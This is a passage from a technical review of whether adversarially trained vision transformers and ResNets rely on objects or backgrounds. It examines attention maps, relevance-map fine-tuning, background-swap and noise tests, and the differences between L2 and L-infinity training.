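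Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi created this kind of robust but irrelevant feature. They slightly raised the red values of most CIFAR-10 pictures in the first five classes and the green values of most pictures in the other five, and gave the remaining pictures the opposite tint. They then trained ResNet-18 networks on versions of the dataset that varied in how reliably the tint predicted the label, and attacked them on test pictures with the same tints. Accuracy under attack was higher when the tint was more reliable, and the gain was up to four times as large as on unattacked pictures. The networks became more robust by using a tint that had nothing to do with the object, so a map that shows a robust adapter attending to the object does not confirm the theory of robust features, nor would attention to the background refute it.

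### Attention after adversarial training

In independent work, Croce and Hein plotted the class token's attention in the last block of two DeiT-S networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially at 4/255. In the normal network, the maps from the six heads were mostly sparse and similar to one another. In the robust network, attention was concentrated on the object, and different heads had high weights on different parts of it. They found a similar difference for XCiT-S.

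XCiT's internal keys tend to be larger in important regions of an image. Maps of key size for the normal network had bright patches at random positions as well as on meaningful features. The robust network's maps did not have these stray patches, and its heads picked out similar parts of the dog in all three dog pictures.

Croce and Hein's maps avoid the flaw in TORA-ViT's because they come from separate networks, whose weights do not have to add up to 1 between them. But Croce and Hein too judged the maps by eye. The normal and robust networks also came from different developers, so differences in training other than the attacks may have affected the maps.

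One of their experiments changed the image itself by placing an adversarial square of 16 by 16 pixels at each of 365 positions and optimizing its contents for 100 steps. In robust networks, including a ResNet-50, the square did the most damage where it covered features specific to the class. In normal networks, the damage was not related to the object in this way. This supports the view that robust networks get much of their evidence from the object, though it does not rule out that they also use the background.

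The class token can concentrate on the object without attending to fewer patches. *PatchGuard* (2025), which detects abnormal regions in images, sorted brain scans into five groups by how many tokens each token attended to in the last layer of a ViT-Base. Scans with more widely spread attention were less vulnerable to attack, and the adversarially trained network spread its attention more widely than the normal one. This is compatible with the maps of Croce and Hein, since attention that covers a whole dog is more spread out than attention on a few isolated patches.

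*PatchGuard* also gives a theoretical argument that sparse attention should be easier to attack. In the simplest case, a token divides its attention equally among $k$ patches, so a change to one patch's value moves the token by only $1/k$ of that change. Spreading attention this way helps against an attacker who can alter a few patches, but it offers less protection against an L-infinity attacker, who can alter all of them and may be able to push every value in the same direction.

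Attention can also change while the features stay much the same. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on 10,000 ImageNet images corrupted with either blur or random noise. These were ordinary corruptions, not the adversarial attacks the title suggests. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%, but it did not help with noise, nor did training on noise help with blur.

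Gao and colleagues measured how widely each token spreads its attention by the entropy of its weights,

$$H_i = -\sum_j A_{ij}\log A_{ij}.$$

Attention spread equally over all 197 tokens has an entropy of 5.28, while attention spread equally over only ten has an entropy of 2.30. Fine-tuning on blur changed the difference in entropy between clean and blurred pictures. Gao and colleagues suggest that the network learned to focus on more specific patches, but they interpret the sign of this difference in opposite ways in successive paragraphs. The result shows that attention changed, but not whether it became more or less concentrated.

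Gao and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on the output of the second-last block. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents each token as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. For each picture, they compared the active features before and after blurring. The similarities had almost the same distribution in the original and fine-tuned networks, so they found no sign of a fundamental change in the representations. The comparison is indirect, because two networks could have different features that are equally sensitive to blur. Training on attacks could also change features more than training on blur does.

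### Is attention an explanation?

Some methods use the size of attention as a measure of importance. *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (2022) saves computation by dropping patches with low attention during training, on the assumption that they contribute little to the gradient the attack needs. It cites earlier work that found a link between a token's attention and its salience.

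A patch's contribution depends on its value as well as its attention weight, so a brighter patch on an attention map does not necessarily contribute more. A patch with a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.08, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a value of 5 contributes 1. The first would be four times as bright on the map, but the second contributes more than twelve times as much. In TORA-ViT, the effect of a gate weight similarly depends on how much the two adapters' outputs differ. Where the outputs are nearly equal, it hardly matters which adapter has the higher weight.

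Maps of the last block have the same problem with mixed tokens as TORA-ViT's maps. A class token that attends only to the cow may still receive information about the grass, because earlier blocks mixed it into the cow's tokens. Croce and Hein's attention maps are therefore compatible with a model that relies substantially on the background.

Adversarial attacks give another reason to doubt attention maps. Lovisotto and colleagues found that ordinary gradient attacks do little to redirect attention, so an attack can change the network's answer while leaving the attention map almost unchanged. Researchers who rely on the map to study robustness could then miss the change they need to explain.

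Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, avoided some of these problems by using relevance maps, which combine the attention weights with gradients of the predicted class. They found that ordinary vision transformers often had high relevance on the background, even when more than 90% confident. They then fine-tuned the networks to change the maps, with the loss

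$$0.8\,(2L_{\text{bg}} + 0.3L_{\text{fg}}) + 0.2L_{\text{class}}.$$

The first term penalizes relevance on the background, the second penalizes low relevance on the object, and the third penalizes departures from the network's original prediction. Training used only 1,500 pictures, three from each of 500 classes, with outlines of the objects.

| Test set | ViT-B before | ViT-B after | Average change over seven networks |
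|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.5% | 80.3% | −0.8 points |
| ImageNet-A | 16.0% | 24.1% | +5.8 points |
| ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions) | 35.1% | 42.2% | +5.0 points |
| ImageNet-R | 33.8% | 36.3% | +2.7 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.4% | 36.2% | +0.9 points |

Chefer and colleagues also measured how well the maps matched the objects, which the TORA-ViT paper did not do. For ViT-B, the share of pixels the map correctly assigned to object or background rose from 76.3% to 82.1%. Outlines from an automatic method worked about as well as outlines made by people.

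The smaller gains on drawings and renditions fit the explanation that the networks learned to depend less on backgrounds, since such pictures often have a plain background or none. The experiment therefore suggests that relevance maps contain useful information about what a network relies on. It is not conclusive, because fine-tuning could have improved accuracy in some other way. Repeating it with random regions in place of the objects would help settle this. The experiment also concerns robustness to changes of scene, viewpoint or style, which can move in the opposite direction from robustness to attacks.

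Trivedy, Almalki and Latecki (2025), in *Learning Object Focused Attention*, trained attention directly, using a loss that encourages each patch on an object to attend only to patches of the same class. They report better results on unfamiliar and adversarially corrupted images. However, the published formula applies a softmax to a table of ones and zeros, which leaves some weight on background patches. If 40 of 196 patches belong to the object, the target still puts 59% of the attention outside it. Either the code differs from the formula or the improvement did not require attention to stay on the object.

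### Changing the background or the object

A more direct way to test whether a network uses a region is to change it and measure the effect on accuracy. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this in *Noise or Signal* with ImageNet-9, a set of pictures from nine broad classes such as "dog", "bird" and "vehicle". They cut out each object and placed it on a background from another picture of the same class in one version, and on a background from a random class in a second version. The background gap is the accuracy on the first version minus the accuracy on the second. Both versions contain cut-out objects, so traces of the editing affect them equally.

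For ordinary convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, the gap was between 6 and 14 points. One ResNet-50's accuracy, for example, fell from 82.3% to 76.3%. Backgrounds also contain a lot of information by themselves. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on pictures without the objects, and these networks reached about 40 to 50% accuracy on normal pictures, compared with 11% for guessing. When the researchers searched for the worst background for each object, 87.5% of the objects had at least one that made the network classify the picture as the background's class.

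They also trained a network on objects with random backgrounds. It was 17.3 points more accurate on such pictures than a network trained on the originals, and its saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect the answer, highlighted more of the object. Both results suggest that the network relied more on the object, but the accuracy test is stronger evidence than the maps.

A plain background removes competing information, but it may itself be an unusual input for the network. To guard against this, *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places each object on black, on white and on random noise with a frequency spectrum similar to that of natural images.

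Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added noise instead of replacing the background. They collected RIVAL10, about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes with outlines of the objects, and added random noise either to the object or to everything else. If $a_{\text{bg}}$ is the accuracy with a noisy background, $a_{\text{fg}}$ the accuracy with a noisy object and $\bar a$ the average of the two, then the relative foreground sensitivity is

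$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{\text{bg}}-a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}.$$

The denominator is the largest difference possible for that average, so networks can be compared even if some resist noise better overall. If a network is 80% accurate with noisy backgrounds and 60% accurate with noisy objects, the result is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. A positive value means that noise on the object reduces accuracy more than noise on the background.

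Adversarially trained ResNets had lower relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) than ordinary ones, so they depended relatively more on the background. Unlike ResNets, transformers had a higher RFS as the noise grew stronger, so they became relatively less sensitive to the background. The results also depended on the object's class, and for many pictures of ships and birds, noise in the background did more harm than noise on the object. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues report that saliency maps alone did not reveal the trends they found with noise.

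### The effect of the attack's norm

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi extended these tests to twenty adversarially trained ResNets, half trained on L2 and half on L-infinity attacks. Besides ImageNet-9 and RIVAL10, they used Waterbirds, which places land birds and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, and Salient ImageNet-1M, which marks the important regions for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

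| Result compared with ordinary training | L2 training | L-infinity training |
|---|---|---|
| Larger background gap on ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 networks | 5 of 10 |
| Larger loss from mismatched backgrounds on Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Lower relative sensitivity to the object, RIVAL10 | Yes | Yes |
| Lower relative sensitivity to the important regions, Salient ImageNet-1M | Yes | No |

L2 training can have a large effect. With random backgrounds, a ResNet-50 trained at an L2 radius of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The evidence on L-infinity training is mixed.

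The linear model that they use to explain background reliance also accounts for this difference. If a model multiplies its features by weights $\theta$ and adds them up, the most that an attacker with an $L_p$ limit of $\varepsilon$ can change the output is

$$\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The damage from an L-infinity attack is therefore proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, and the damage from an L2 attack is proportional to the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose an object feature and a background feature always have the same value on clean pictures. A model can put a weight of 1 on the object, or 0.5 on each, and give the same clean answers. Splitting the weight reduces the damage from an L2 attack from $\varepsilon$ to about $0.71\varepsilon$. The damage from an L-infinity attack is $\varepsilon$ in both cases, so using the background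 doesn't make the model more robust to it.

If the background feature has a larger scale, with values three times as large, a weight of 1/3 on the background alone gives the same clean output, and the damage from an L-infinity attack falls to $0.33\varepsilon$. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi suggest that backgrounds have a larger scale in RIVAL10 than in Salient ImageNet-1M. RIVAL10 has only ten very different classes, so it takes a big change to make one class's background resemble another's, while a small change may be enough among the 1,000 classes of Salient ImageNet-1M.

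The robust vision transformers discussed so far were mostly trained against L-infinity attacks with 1,000 classes, the combination for which the evidence of greater background reliance is weakest. The only adversarially trained networks in the two studies were ResNets, and the transformers in the RIVAL10 study had ordinary or contrastive training. Neither study therefore shows how adversarial training affects a transformer, which is the subject of Li and Xu's claim. The ResNet results do show that adversarial training does not always direct a network towards the object.

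### Shape, texture and unusual photographs

Adversarial training nearly doubled the accuracy of Rebuffi and colleagues' ViT-B/16 networks on the conflict stimuli, which is strong behavioural evidence that the robust network relies more on shape. These pictures also show why location is a poor guide to the kind of feature a network uses. A cat's outline and the elephant skin inside it occupy the same area, so an attention map could be bright on the cat whichever of the two determined the answer.

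Rebuffi and colleagues also compared filters in the patch embedding. Networks co-trained mainly on attacked pictures had filters resembling those of a purely adversarial network, while training mainly on clean pictures gave filters like those of an ordinary one. In between, the filters looked different from both, so a balanced network may learn a new set of features instead of a simple mixture of the two. This is again a judgment by eye, but it concerns the features themselves rather than where attention falls.

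Results on ImageNet-A fit less well with the idea that robustness means attending to the object. Li and Xu describe this test set as showing objects in unusual contexts or orientations, and Chefer and colleagues improved accuracy on it by steering relevance towards the object. Yet in the networks of Rebuffi and colleagues, adversarial training cut ImageNet-A accuracy by more than half and clean accuracy by only 7% of its value. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.9 had a similar effect in TORA-ViT, although the maps suggest that the gate then favoured an adapter specialized in objects.

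Losing fragile but useful detail could explain this fall even if a robust network attends more to the object, because ImageNet-A contains pictures that are difficult for many reasons. Measuring TORA-ViT's background gap at each λ would separate the two effects better. If the accuracy adapter mainly supplies context and the robustness adapter mainly supplies the object, the gap should shrink as a share of accuracy when λ rises. A second test could force the gate to use the accuracy adapter on the object and the robustness adapter on the background, and then the reverse. If Li and Xu are right that the fragile features lie in the background, the first arrangement should be more robust, because those features would then pass through the robustness adapter.
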